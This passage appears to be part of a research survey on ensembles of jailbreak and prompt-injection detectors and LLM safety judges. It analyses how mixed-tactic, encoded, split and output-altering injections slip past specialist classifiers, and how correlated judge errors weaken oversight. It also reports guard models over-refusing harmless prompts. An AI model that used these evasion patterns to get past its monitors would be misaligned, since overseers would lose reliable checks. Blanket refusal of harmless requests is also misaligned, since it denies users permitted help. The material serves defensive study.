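A guardrail can stop more attacks by making the model more likely to refuse all requests, harmful or not. *How Jailbreak Defenses Work and Ensemble?* (Long, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calls this a "safety shift" and separates defenses that work this way from those that use "harmfulness discrimination", which widens the gap between how the model treats harmful and harmless requests. The paper evaluates 28 defenses, including combinations, on models that accept both images and text.

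On one benchmark, fine-tuning a model on safety examples raised the share of harmful requests it refused from 14% to 50%, but lowered the share of harmless requests it answered from 97% to 88%. Analyzing the intention behind each request raised the first share only to 20%, but it also raised the second to 99%. Combining defenses with the same mechanism strengthened that mechanism's effect, including its drawbacks. Pairing a defense of each kind gave a better balance between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones.

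Long and colleagues did not study external classifiers, but the distinction between a safety shift and improved discrimination applies to these classifiers too. Adding a classifier under an any-flag rule is partly a safety shift, since it can only add flags. Lu and colleagues' tests and Kang and Li's jailbreak test can't separate the two effects because they include no harmless requests. Kang and Li's six benchmarks include harmless requests, so they are better evidence that combining scores improved discrimination.

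### Where the categories disagree

Dividing work among specialists requires a list of categories, and published lists differ in which attacks they cover and how they sort them. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, sort single-prompt jailbreaks by how they work, into four families, eight categories and 17 mechanisms. Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025), in *Guarding the Guardrails*, also sort by mechanism, but use seven families and include attacks spread over several turns. *The Art of the Jailbreak* (2026) sorts prompts by the cyberattack they would support, such as phishing.

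The same category name can refer to different things. Giarrusso and colleagues use "privilege escalation" to mean a prompt that falsely claims the user or the model has special permissions. In *The Art of the Jailbreak*, it means a type of computer intrusion that the attacker wants help with. A specialist classifier trained on one would be unlikely to recognize the other.

The taxonomies also differ in how they label attacks that combine techniques. Maple and colleagues assign each attack only to its dominant mechanism, which makes coverage easy to count. Giarrusso and colleagues allow several labels and note that attackers often combine role play with other techniques. If a developer trains specialists on data with one label per attack, a role-play prompt that also pressures the model will be a positive example for only one of them.

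Lists of harms also differ. Ghosh and colleagues point out that Llama Guard's taxonomy puts violence and hate in one category, while theirs separates them. Mo and colleagues merged hate speech with discrimination because the two often occur together. Labels can differ even when the list is the same. Mo and colleagues had three language models from different companies label 32,460 conversations using the same 15 categories. The three models' labels matched completely for only 62% of the conversations, and people had to settle the rest.

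Tests organized by category can also exaggerate coverage. In *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?*, Maiorano (2026) tested simple defenses on five categories from a widely used list of risks to language-model applications. A rate limit appeared to prevent leaks of sensitive information only because it cut off the test before the leak could happen. Rewording the prompts within a category reduced the share that a phrase filter blocked, by 15 percentage points for jailbreaks and 25 for attempts to extract the system's instructions.

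### How an attack falls between categories

An attack can get past a set of specialists because no specialist covers its type, because the system sends it to the wrong specialist, or because it mixes types and gives each specialist only weak evidence.

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear example of an unlisted type of harm. It studies a guard model that the security company Sangfor runs for its customers, some of whom wanted to block misinformation about territorial sovereignty. Ming and colleagues tested eight published guard models on this category. None scored above 28 on F1, and four, from three model families, scored below 1. Those four caught almost none of the misinformation, so combining them would have helped very little. Some of the models tested handle Chinese poorly, and their developers may never have considered this content harmful,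 which could explain the low scores.

Lu and colleagues' system also has this kind of gap. They list requests in rare languages or unusual fonts as a separate type of jailbreak, but they build specialists only for suffixes and deceptive wording, and they don't test the system on that separate type.

Routing errors are especially serious when specialists are trained to ignore harms outside their own categories. RouteGuard trains each specialist to answer "none" when an input contains no harm in that specialist's category, even if the input is harmful in another way. This reduces false alarms, but it also means that a specialist will probably pass an attack routed to it by mistake.

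An attack that mixes several tactics can get past specialists that each look for only one. Suppose a school's homework assistant may explain topics but must not write graded essays. Of its three specialists, one looks for false claims to be a teacher, another for requests disguised as fiction, and the third for pressure such as urgent deadlines. A pupil writes that a substitute teacher needs, within the hour, a story in which the hero reads aloud a complete essay on the French Revolution.

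Each specialist's score is the number of standard deviations a request falls above the average for allowed requests, and each specialist flags scores above 2.7. If scores for allowed requests follow independent bell curves, the three specialists together block 1% of these requests. The pupil's message scores 2.5, 2.4 and 2.3, so no specialist flags it. But its total is 7.2, and only about one allowed request in 60,000 has a total that high. Blocking requests with totals above 4.0 would also block 1% of allowed requests, and it would catch this message.

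The scores may not be independent, because all three specialists might react to the same features of a request. If each pair of scores had a correlation of 0.5, about one allowed request in 600 would reach a total of 7.2. The limit on the total would have to rise to 5.7 to keep false alarms at 1%, but the message would still exceed it. Evidence can also be split between a prompt and its response, and then even pooling the scores of every classifier that reads the prompt may not be enough.

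### Pooled scores

Pooling solves the pupil's case but weakens the defense against simpler attacks. The next table continues the example, with independent scores and a total false alarm rate of at most 1%. A mixed request raises each of the three scores by 2 on average, while a request that uses one trick raises only one score, by 4.

| Rule | Mixed requests missed | Single-trick requests missed |
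|---|---|---|
| Any specialist above its limit | 44% | 10% |
| Total score above a limit | 13% | 51% |
| Either of these, with half the false alarms allotted to each | at most 19% | at most 14% |

The total score works badly against an attack that uses a single trick, because the two specialists that detect nothing unusual add only noise. Using both rules is a good compromise here, although each then needs a stricter threshold to keep false alarms at 1%. The best balance between the rules depends on how common mixed attacks are, which attackers can change.

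Kang and Li's rules used the same underlying classifiers as the highest-score method and beat it on all six benchmarks, which supports pooling in practice. But their categories are types of harm, so the results are less informative about pooling evidence of different attack techniques.

### A generalist alongside the specialists

A generalist can check every input without a router and need not be limited to harms in one field. Mo and colleagues' fine-tuned generalist was nearly as good as their whole system at detecting unsafe inputs, so it would be a good candidate to run alongside the specialists. The benefit would depend on how many of the unsafe inputs missed by the system it would catch, which Mo and colleagues do not report. If an input were treated as unsafe whenever any classifier flagged it, the generalist's false alarms would also add to the specialists' false alarms.

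A generalist might also learn to recognize the style of a jailbreak regardless of the harm involved. Three of the eight models that Maple and colleagues tested gave fewer unsafe responses to jailbreaks than to the same requests asked plainly, possibly because they refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak. This could help with unlisted harms, but it can also block harmless prompts. Before an update, Sangfor's guard model caught 97% of harmful role-play prompts but also blocked 67% of harmless ones.

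### Anomaly detectors and catch-all categories

An anomaly detector flags inputs that differ from the training data, so it needs no list of attack types. Ming and colleagues tested a guardrail called AdaptiveGuard, which uses such a detector to trigger learning about new threats. The detector flagged nothing for two kinds of misinformation, because the text looked ordinary. For four other new threats, it flagged 20–60% of the examples. About half the examples in each batch were harmless, so some of the flags were probably false alarms.

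Ming and colleagues' own detector compares conversations by meaning instead of surface form. It measures how far a conversation is from the ten most similar ones in the training data, and treats it as unusual if that distance is greater than for about 99% of the training data. Staff review unusual conversations only when at least 30 similar ones accumulate. The detector blocks nothing itself, so it causes no false alarms for users, but it also doesn't stop an attack as it happens. A single careful attacker may also never produce the 30 similar conversations needed for a review.

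Another option is to add a category for anything that fits nowhere else. The "Other" category in Ghosh and colleagues' taxonomy covers only nine rarer harms, including fraud and malware. It received 132 of about 26,000 labels, too few to teach a classifier much. The taxonomy also has a "Needs Caution" category for ambiguous cases, which received about 3,500.

Ghosh and colleagues trained one version of Llama Guard to treat "Needs Caution" as unsafe and another to treat it as safe. On two outside benchmarks, the stricter version had lower F1 scores (0.68 against 0.77, and 0.64 against 0.68), but the two versions were almost equally good at ranking harmful inputs above harmless ones. Treating the category as unsafe seems to have changed how readily the model flags inputs without making it better at telling harmful inputs from harmless ones. Long and colleagues call this kind of change a safety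 shift.

### Regular revision

Revising the categories has the strongest evidence from real use. Between April and June 2026, Sangfor's automated system updated its guard model to handle 14 of 15 new threats, failing only on an attack in a language with little training data. Staff had previously handled three or four threats a month. For the six threats that Ming and colleagues describe in detail, each update took 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work.

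False alarms fell as well. For gambling, the share of harmful requests caught rose from 43% to 99%, while the share of harmless requests blocked fell from 18% to 1.5%. For role-play prompts, the false alarm rate fell from 67% to 1.7%. Ming and colleagues achieved this partly by training on harmless examples that closely resembled the harmful ones. Performance on six general safety benchmarks hardly changed or improved slightly.

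Ease of revision is a weak reason to prefer specialists when guard models are small. Mo and colleagues argue that specialists are easier to revise because a developer can add one for a new harm and retrain only the router. In their experiment, this preserved earlier abilities better than fine-tuning a generalist on one new harm after another. But Sangfor avoids that loss of abilities in its generalist guard model by retraining from the original language model on all the data collected so far, which takes about six hours on eight processors.

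Both approaches first need examples of a new attack type. Sangfor's system starts an update only after staff confirm a threat and collect at least 30 examples, so its guard model has not been trained on a new type when the first attacks arrive.

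## Tests on attack types withheld from training

Researchers can estimate how a classifier will handle the first attacks of a new type by leaving every example of a known type out of the training data, then testing the classifier on that type. The example of the four specialists used an invented miss rate of 95% on the new type. In the studies below, measured miss rates on withheld types range from zero to 82%.

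Researchers more often set aside a random share of their data for testing, so the test prompts contain the same types of attack as the training prompts, come from the same sources, and sometimes repeat the same sentences. The gap between a classifier's score on this test and its score on withheld attack types indicates how much it relies on having seen similar attacks before.

### Three withheld types of prompt injection

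Akhi (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3*, built a set of 5,441 synthetic prompts. Most contain a task, such as summarizing or translating, and a short document. Malicious and harmless instructions both appear inside the document and after it, and some harmless ones use words typical of attacks, such as "ignore". A classifier therefore can't rely on position or single words.

Akhi fine-tuned a small language model to classify these prompts. On a random split, the classifier labeled every prompt correctly, but this means little because 70% of the test prompts began with the same 50 characters as some training prompt. Akhi also withheld three types of attack from training: instructions disguised by an encoding, instructions split into parts, and attacks in other languages. Accuracy was then 75.5%, compared with 66% for calling every prompt an attack. In repeated runs, all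 the attacks the classifier missed belonged to the withheld types.

The average hides a large difference between types. The classifier caught 88% of the split instructions but only 18% of the disguised ones. (The test had only eight attacks in other languages, too few to say much.)

Training on more prompts or starting from a larger model made no consistent difference, but adding 24 examples of split and disguised attacks raised accuracy from 66.7% to 96.5% on a test of the remaining attacks of these two types and the harmless prompts. The classifier also caught nearly all attacks in encodings that the 24 examples did not contain. But it had largely learned to treat the form itself as an attack. When Akhi put harmless instructions into unfamiliar encodings, the classifier wrongly flagged 8% of them before the addition and 91% after it. Including harmless look-alikes in the training data,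 as Sangfor does, can reduce this problem.

### Dataset shortcuts

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) withheld whole datasets instead of attack types. Fomin combined 18 public datasets, containing about 105,000 prompts in total, and trained probes on four open language models. The probes were compared by AUC, the chance that a probe scores a random attack above a random harmless prompt, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. With random splits, all four probes scored above 0.99. On withheld datasets, they scored between 0.83 and 0.92, a drop of 8.0 to 16.5 points. For a probe on a Llama model with eight billion parameters, the AUC fell from 0.996 to 0.912, so the probe ranked a harmless prompt above an attack about 22 times as often.

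A likely reason is that the datasets are easy to tell apart. Six of them contain only attacks and five contain only harmless prompts, so a probe can often classify a prompt correctly by recognizing which dataset it came from. A separate classifier, given the model's internal features, identified the correct dataset for 96.6% of prompts. But single-class datasets can't be the whole explanation, since Fomin found an average accuracy gap of 12.5 points on five datasets that mix attacks with harmless prompts.

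To see what the probes had learned, Fomin used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into separate features. A feature counts as a dataset shortcut if leaving out a single dataset cuts its weight in the probe by more than half or reverses its sign. Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 were shortcuts on the Llama model (28%) and 22 on a Gemma model (44%). With cutoffs other than one half, the share on the Llama model ranges from 14% to 56%.

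Fomin does not attribute the gap to the shortcuts. Removing the 14 shortcut features changed the AUC by only 0.1 points, because the remaining features made up for them. Seven standard remedies, such as giving small datasets more weight, also failed; the best raised accuracy by 0.7 points.

Fomin also withheld whole categories, so a probe tested on jailbreaks had not trained on jailbreaks from any source. The table shows the probe's accuracy on the Llama model.

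| Test prompts | Only their own dataset withheld | Whole category withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Direct harmful requests | 71.1% | 44.6% |
| Jailbreaks | 70.8% | 69.8% |
| Injections hidden in material the model reads | 62.3% | 61.6% |
| Harmless prompts | 94.2% | 90.5% |

Withholding an entire attack category from training, instead of just the tested dataset, made only direct harmful requests much harder to recognize. For jailbreaks and hidden injections, training on other datasets from the same category helped by about one point, so most of the loss on these attacks seems to come from an unfamiliar source rather than an unfamiliar type. Accuracy also varied more within categories than between them. The probe caught 91% of one withheld set of direct harmful requests and 43% of another.

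The results also depended on which model the probe read. On one withheld set of injections in tool results, the probe on the Llama model caught 99% of attacks and the probe on a small Qwen model caught none. Probes on different models might therefore catch attacks that the others miss, though nobody could have predicted from the random splits which probe would fail.

Specialists may be more likely than generalists to learn dataset shortcuts, because a developer often has only one or two sources of examples for a single type of attack. In Fomin's data, nearly all attempts to extract a password came from two datasets that share a system prompt and contain no harmless prompts. A specialist trained on them could do well in tests just by recognizing that system prompt. Harmless data can also create a shared weakness. If every specialist is trained on harmless examples from the same collection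 of office emails, they may all learn that text formatted as an email is safe and miss an attack hidden in an email.

A detector from the company deepset performed very differently on data from different sources. Akhi found that it caught 98% of the injections in deepset's own public dataset and raised no false alarms, but it had been trained on the training portion of that dataset. On Akhi's prompts, it caught every attack but also flagged 79% of the harmless prompts. Fomin measured a false alarm rate of 82% for a deepset detector.

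### Types of attack that carry over

Other studies found that withholding a type made little difference. Hawkins, Pramar and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks*, withheld each of five types of jailbreak in turn. Their classifier missed 1.7% of jailbreaks on random splits. On withheld types, it missed none for two types, 4% for two others, and 8% for the fifth, prompts that give the model a moral argument for breaking its rules.

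Hawkins and colleagues point out that moral appeals are the type least like the rest, while the two types without misses belong to a group with other members still in the training data. This fits the idea that a classifier does worse the more an attack differs from its training data. But the evidence is limited, because people had labeled only ten moral appeals by hand, and classifiers with accuracies just above 80% assigned types to the unlabeled jailbreaks. Some moral appeals may therefore have stayed in the training data under another label, which would make the test too easy.

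Qin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *BASIS*, come closest to directly comparing specialists with a generalist. Their probes use the protected model's attention weights, which determine how much the model draws on each part of its input. An injected instruction tends to shift attention from the developer's instructions to the text containing the injection. They trained a separate probe on each of six types of injection, tested every probe on all six types, and repeated this for four combinations of task and system prompt. In all four, every specialist had an AUC of 1.000 on the other five types as well as on its own.

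A seventh probe, trained on all six types, had no room to improve on this, but its probabilities were more accurate. Qin and colleagues scored them by log-loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability that a probe gives to the correct answer. The specialists' log-loss was typically 0.15 to 0.27, which corresponds to a probability of about 76–86% on the correct answer. The generalist's was 0.03 to 0.04, which corresponds to about 96–97%.

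The generalist was therefore better calibrated, but the test does not show that it would catch more attacks. It might in practice, because an AUC of 1 means only that some threshold separates each type of attack from harmless inputs. That threshold could differ between types, and a developer can't tune one for a type that has not appeared yet.

Six specialists that each recognize all six attack types are not really specialized, and an ensemble of them would have little diversity. Because they all take the same attention weights as input, an attack that failed to shift those weights would probably get past all six.

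*AttentionSwitch* (Obidov, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results for a defense that is not a classifier. It strengthens or weakens parts of the protected model's attention so that the model refuses more harmful requests. The main version was trained on 15 harmful prompts from three families of attack and 15 harmless prompts. Five models with this defense refused an average of 96.58% of harmful prompts across nine types of attack. When the harmful training prompts were all plain requests without jailbreaks, the models still refused 96.44%. Training on hand-written jailbreaks alone raised the refusal rate to 98.32%.

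These figures seem less surprising given that the undefended models already refused about 71% of the same prompts. Obidov and colleagues also trained each model on refusals of the kind it already gave. Their defense extended an ability the models already had, while a new classifier has to learn the boundary from its examples.

### Why the results differ

One reason is that withheld types differ in how much they share with the training data. Qin and colleagues' six types differ mainly in the words that introduce the injected instruction, and all tell the model to reply with an exact phrase and nothing else. One of Obidov and colleagues' nine types is a plain harmful request, and most of the others add something to such a request without hiding it. Akhi's disguised attacks are different because the encoding removes the familiar words. The split attacks leave more of the words readable, which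 may be why the classifier caught so many of them.

A classifier's input should matter too. An encoded instruction looks nothing like a plain one as text, but if the protected model decodes and follows it, the model's attention may shift in much the same way. This is a guess, because Qin and colleagues did not test encoded instructions. Using a model's internals as input is not enough by itself, since Fomin's probes did that and still lost 8.0 to 16.5 points.

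How the data were built probably explains much of the contrast between these two studies. Qin and colleagues made their attacks by adding injections to the same kinds of text that served as harmless examples, so the source of a text gave no clue to its label. All six attack types also came from one team's templates, while Fomin's datasets came from many teams and had different formats. Perfect transfer among one team's templates is weak evidence of transfer to attacks written by other people.

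Several of these studies tested the second version of a detector released by ProtectAI and got very different results on injections placed in text that a model has to process. The detector caught 8% of them in Fomin's data, 79% in Akhi's, and, depending on the model's task, between 34% and 92% in Qin and colleagues' data. A developer can therefore infer little from the name of an attack type about how well a specialist for that type will do.

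### Confident misses

A classifier can be confident that an unfamiliar attack is harmless. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) tested ProtectAI's detector and two sizes of Meta's Prompt Guard 2. Biswas set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of the harmless prompts in one public dataset, then kept that threshold for other kinds of attack. The miss rate ranged from 1% to 97%, but the average attack probability that a detector gave to the attacks it missed was never more than about 1%.

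The way Biswas measured confidence may account for part of this. A missed attack scores below the threshold, so if a detector scores nearly all harmless prompts close to zero, the threshold will also be close to zero and every miss will look confident. A second measure, the average probability a detector gives to real attacks, avoids this problem because it uses no threshold. For harmful instructions hidden in documents, Prompt Guard 2's average was only about 9%.

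The usual check for overconfidence, calibration error, would not have caught this. It measures how far a classifier's probabilities are from the actual frequencies. In that test it was 0.907 on the attacks but 0.062 over all inputs, which looks good. Only 60 of the 838 inputs were attacks, so they could add at most about 0.065 to the overall error. Biswas proves more generally that *m* confident misses among *N* inputs add at most *m*/*N* to the overall error. In real traffic, where attacks are rare, a detector could miss a whole type of attack and still appear well calibrated.

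Confident misses also weaken ensembles that average or add their members' scores. Suppose a system averages two scores and blocks anything above 0.5. If one classifier gives an attack a score of 0.01, the other has to give it more than 0.99 for the system to block it. An any-flag rule avoids this problem. Adding scores caught the pupil's homework request only because every specialist gave it a somewhat elevated score, and scores near zero would have added almost nothing to the total.

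Biswas also found that all three detectors let through injections that change how a model answers, for example by making it reply in another language, without asking for harmful content. In a controlled experiment, Biswas varied the wording of the instructions and whether they stood alone or inside a document. The detectors responded to harmful-sounding content, not to the presence of an inserted instruction. A general-purpose model acting as a judge had the same blind spot. Some developers might not count a change of language as an attack, but the detectors also passed most of the injections that worked in Biswas's tests on two open models.

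### What results by category imply about joint misses

These detectors come from two companies and share a cause of failure, but that does not establish how often both miss the same attack. Most of the studies above examine one classifier at a time or report each classifier's results separately.

Results by category still limit what the joint miss rate can be. In each category, it can't exceed the better detector's miss rate, and if the two detectors' miss rates add up to more than 100%, it is at least the excess over 100%. The table shows these limits for Akhi's results on the classifier trained without three of the attack types and on ProtectAI's detector. The last row covers human-written injections from deepset's public dataset.

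| Attacks | Number | Akhi's classifier misses | ProtectAI's detector misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disguised by an encoding | 300 | 81.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Split into parts | 180 | 11.9% | 0.6% | at most 0.6% |
| In other languages | 8 | 25% | 12.5% | at most 12.5% |
| Inside a document | 190 | 0% | 21.1% | 0% |
| After a document | 133 | 0% | 19.5% | 0% |
| Human-written | 60 | 77.8% | 63.3% | 41–63% |

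At most 2 of the 811 synthetic attacks in the first five rows (0.2%) get past both detectors. If their misses were independent, multiplying their overall miss rates of 33% and 8% would predict 2.8%. The actual rate is lower because each detector is strong on attack types where the other is weak, as designers of specialists hope. Together they would also flag between 9% and 11% of Akhi's harmless prompts. ProtectAI's perfect score on disguised attacks is less impressive because the detector also flagged 88% of harmless instructions in unfamiliar encodings.

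At least 41% of the human-written injections get past both detectors. Each detector misses most of these attacks by itself, so 49% would be expected to get past both even if their errors were independent. The sample is small, but the difference from the synthetic attacks is too large to be chance. A developer who had tested the pair only on the synthetic prompts would have expected almost no joint misses.

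In Fomin's results, three detectors that read only text (Prompt Guard 2, Llama Guard and a Llama model acting as a judge) caught 37%, 27% and 7% of the injections hidden in documents and emails. Even if no two of them caught the same attack, together they would have caught less than 72%, so all three missed at least 28%. Fomin's probe caught 67% of these attacks without having trained on the datasets they came from, though it also flagged 6.8% of harmless prompts. Adding the probe under an any-flag rule would leave between zero and a third of the attacks undetected, depending on how many of the attacks missed by the probe are caught by the text-reading detectors. Finding the exact share would require comparing the detectors' verdicts on each prompt.

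## Joint errors counted on fixed test sets

Researchers have compared the errors of hundreds of language models case by case on the same general questions, but have rarely done this for safety classifiers. The results are still relevant because guard models and LLM judges are language models too.

### Language models share wrong answers

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong. The average was 60%, compared with 33% for random guessing among three wrong options. In a second collection, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for guessing.

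Models from the same developer agreed more often, but accuracy mattered more. In the group of 71, sharing a developer added about 2 percentage points of agreement. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13 points more often than two models of average accuracy. This may be because accurate models prefer wrong answers that are nearly right, a possibility Kim and colleagues mention as a limit of their measure.

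For classifiers that answer only "harmful" or "harmless", what matters is how often they are wrong on the same inputs. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use a measure that comes closer to this:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the agreement expected from two models with the same accuracies and unrelated mistakes. For two classifiers that give yes-or-no verdicts and have equal miss rates, the measure equals φ. Goel and colleagues also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Replacing every judge with a better one may therefore reduce each judge's misses but make the remaining misses overlap more.

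They also had nine models grade the answers of 39 others without an answer key. All nine gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after adjustment for those models' accuracy. This is a reason to be cautious about using a model to judge the responses of a similar one, although grading answers is a different task from spotting harm.

Errors in the answer key can inflate all of these counts. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, Bradley (2024) found seven questions on which at least 36 of 37 models gave the same answer and were marked wrong. In six of them, the key was wrong or more than one option was correct. Such errors probably don't explain most of the overlap. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), which tested models on rough numerical estimates, reports that removing the 5.5% of questions with doubtful answers changed the models'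 average error per question by only 5.3%. But people disagree more about what counts as harmful than about numbers, so it is worth rechecking the label of any attack that every classifier appears to miss.

### How many independent votes a panel contains

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine judges from seven model families on 1,000 sentence pairs. The judges decided whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli took the majority's answer as correct. The judges were wrong on 28% to 36% of the pairs, and the average φ between two judges' errors was 0.39.

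Kohli converts this correlation into a number of votes with a formula from survey statistics. If k judges err independently, the variance of their average error is 1/k of a single judge's. If every two judges have correlation φ, it is (1 + (k − 1)φ)/k of a single judge's. The panel is therefore as informative as a smaller number of independent judges:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

For the nine judges this gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.2. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise this number above 1/φ, or about 2.6.

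The majority vote was right on 72.0% of the pairs, hardly better than the best single judge (71.8%). If the judges had made the same number and kinds of errors independently, the vote would have been right on about 94%. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average φ to 0.46.

The important cases for an any-flag rule are those that every judge gets wrong. There were 51 of these, whereas fewer than one would be expected if the judges' errors were independent. In about half of the mistakes on these cases, a judge reported a contradiction where there was none, which suggests a shared bias.

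Kohli attributes little of the shortfall to difficulty. Grouping the sentence pairs by how much people disagreed about them accounted for 7% of the shortfall with three groups and 13.5% with ten. But what people find easy may be hard for language models, so human disagreement is a weak substitute for difficulty in Eckhardt and Lee's sense.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compared small open models with three newer and much stronger judges (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5). Each judge picked the better of two responses in 400 cases from a general data set and 300 from a safety data set.

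| Judges | Data | Average accuracy | Mean error correlation | Effective votes | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | General | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| Three strong models | General | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Eleven mixed models | General | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |
| Five small open models | Safety | 65% | 0.29 | 2.3 | 69.0% |
| Three strong models | Safety | 71% | 0.60 | 1.4 | 68.0% |
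| Eleven mixed models | Safety | 67% | 0.25 | 3.1 | 71.3% |

On the general data, the strong models made few errors but shared many of them. Their vote still beat the mixed panel's, which had nearly three times as many effective votes, so accuracy can matter more than independence. On the safety data, the strong models lost most of their advantage, and their majority vote was less accurate than their average member. Some of these shared errors may come from disputed labels, since Hossain and colleagues concede that a consistent bias in the labels could distort their estimates.

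A low average correlation can also hide shared errors. In one experiment, Hossain and colleagues reversed the correct answers to cases where the votes already cast by a group of similarly biased judges would then count as wrong. As they reversed more answers, the average correlation between judges' votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07. This made the panel look more independent, but its majority decisions became less reliable.

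Even the correlations between every pair of models in a large set can understate how often all of them fail together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models. All 67 failed on 17 of the problems, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted only 2.3%. With so few joint failures, the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 8%, but that whole range is above the prediction.

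### Choosing models that differ

A developer who buys classifiers from several companies may still get shared errors. In Kohli's panel, pairs of judges from the same family had an average φ of 0.44, compared with 0.39 for pairs from different families. Each of the three most correlated pairs combined judges from different families. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each family, the number of effective votes fell from 2.2 to 1.9, because the best judges tended to fail on the same difficult items.

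Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show why lower correlation may bring little benefit. They asked 15 open models to judge whether claims were true, using both the models' text answers and probes on their activations. Pairing models from different families instead of the same family lowered the correlation between their probes' errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both probes accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of probe it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Much of the joint error comes from each probe's own error rate, which changing families does not reliably lower. The share of false claims that both probes accepted ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so measuring a particular pair is far more useful than knowing which families its models come from.

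Two probes accepted the same false claim 9.1% of the time, compared with 13.3% for two text answers. This difference came entirely from the probes' higher accuracy, since their errors were at least as correlated (0.28 against 0.25). These figures cover only pairs of the same type, and a probe and a text-reading judge might share fewer errors.

*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) proposes a way to choose models without labelled data. The method compresses two models' responses to the same open-ended prompts, first separately and then together. The more structure the responses share, the more space compressing them together saves. After correcting for length and character frequency, Tieman and Markou found that pairs with less in common gave the same wrong answer less often on all ten benchmarks, though the average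 correlation was modest (−0.22). Groups of five models chosen this way gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers under majority vote than equally capable groups. The method could help a developer shortlist models, but it can't replace counting joint misses.

### Pattern rules and judges on agent actions

Yang counted joint misses among safety classifiers. The test set has 1,119 proposed actions by AI agents. A safeguard should block 560 of them, allow 379 and warn about 180. Yang tested a layer of 174 pattern rules and four general-purpose models acting as judges, GPT-5.5 and three Claude models (Haiku, Sonnet and Opus). Nobody adapted the actions to get past these classifiers.

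Haiku and Opus each missed 59 of the 560 dangerous actions, or 10.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be expected to miss the same action 1.1% of the time, but they both missed 29 actions, or 5.2%. Haiku missed about half of the actions that Opus missed.

The rules missed 13.4% of the dangerous actions, more than either judge, but they caught 52 of the 59 that Opus missed. Both missed the other seven, or 1.3% of the dangerous actions, which is close to the rate expected if their errors were independent. In Littlewood and Miller's terms, the actions that are hard for pattern rules seem nearly unrelated to those that are hard for language models in these data.

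### Counting equivalent layers

Yang expresses such results as a number of equivalent layers:

equivalent layers = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g)

where g is the geometric mean of the classifiers' miss rates. This is how many independent classifiers, each with miss rate g, would produce the observed joint miss rate. For Haiku and Opus, g is 0.105, so the result is ln 0.052 / ln 0.105, or about 1.3. For the rules and Opus it is 2.1.

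Equivalent layers measure how rarely everything fails at once, while Kohli's effective votes measure how reliable an average of the judges' errors is. Kohli's nine judges were worth about 2.6 equivalent layers, because all nine were wrong on 5.1% of the sentence pairs, but only 2.2 effective votes.

The scale starts at 1 only if the classifiers have equal miss rates. For the earlier pair that misses 2% and 40% of attacks with complete overlap, the formula gives 1.6 even though the weaker classifier adds nothing. Yang therefore reports the lowest possible value, ln(lowest miss rate) / ln(g), next to each result. For a crude list of 50 patterns that missed 86% of dangerous actions, this floor was above 1.8 with every judge, so the list's scores of more than 1.9 are very weak evidence of independence.

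A "review" verdict, which refers the action to a human, counts as a catch in the numbers above for Haiku, Opus and the rules, but as a miss in the table.

| Classifiers | Dangerous actions that all of them missed (of 560) | Equivalent layers | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two judges (six pairs) | 27–53 | 1.2–1.4 | 1.0–1.2 |
| All four judges | 19 | 1.65 | 1.1 |
| Rules and one judge (four pairs) | 7–14 | 1.9–2.1 | 1.0–1.1 |
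| Rules and all four judges | 2 | 2.8 | 1.1 |

Combining the rules with any single judge let through fewer dangerous actions than combining all four judges. The median correlation (φ) was 0.43 between two judges and 0.01 between the rules and a judge. The judges' overlap resembles the overlap Alotaibi and Ahmed found among seven jailbreak safeguards.

The pattern was steadier than the accuracy of the individual judges. Yang found that the older Opus 4.8 had answered 50 of the 112 batches sent to Opus 5, so Yang repeated the experiment with fixed versions of the three Claude models. The ranges for equivalent layers hardly changed. But Sonnet 5 had missed 95 dangerous actions and raised 4 false alarms, while Sonnet 4.6 missed 21 and raised 76.

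### What another classifier adds

A classifier's own miss rate was a poor guide to its value in a set. Yang took each possible set of three judges, identified the dangerous actions it missed, and counted how many of them the fourth judge or the rules would catch. Summed over the four sets, the fourth judge caught 22 and the rules caught 86, although the judges' average miss rate (13.3%) was about the same as the rules' (13.9%).

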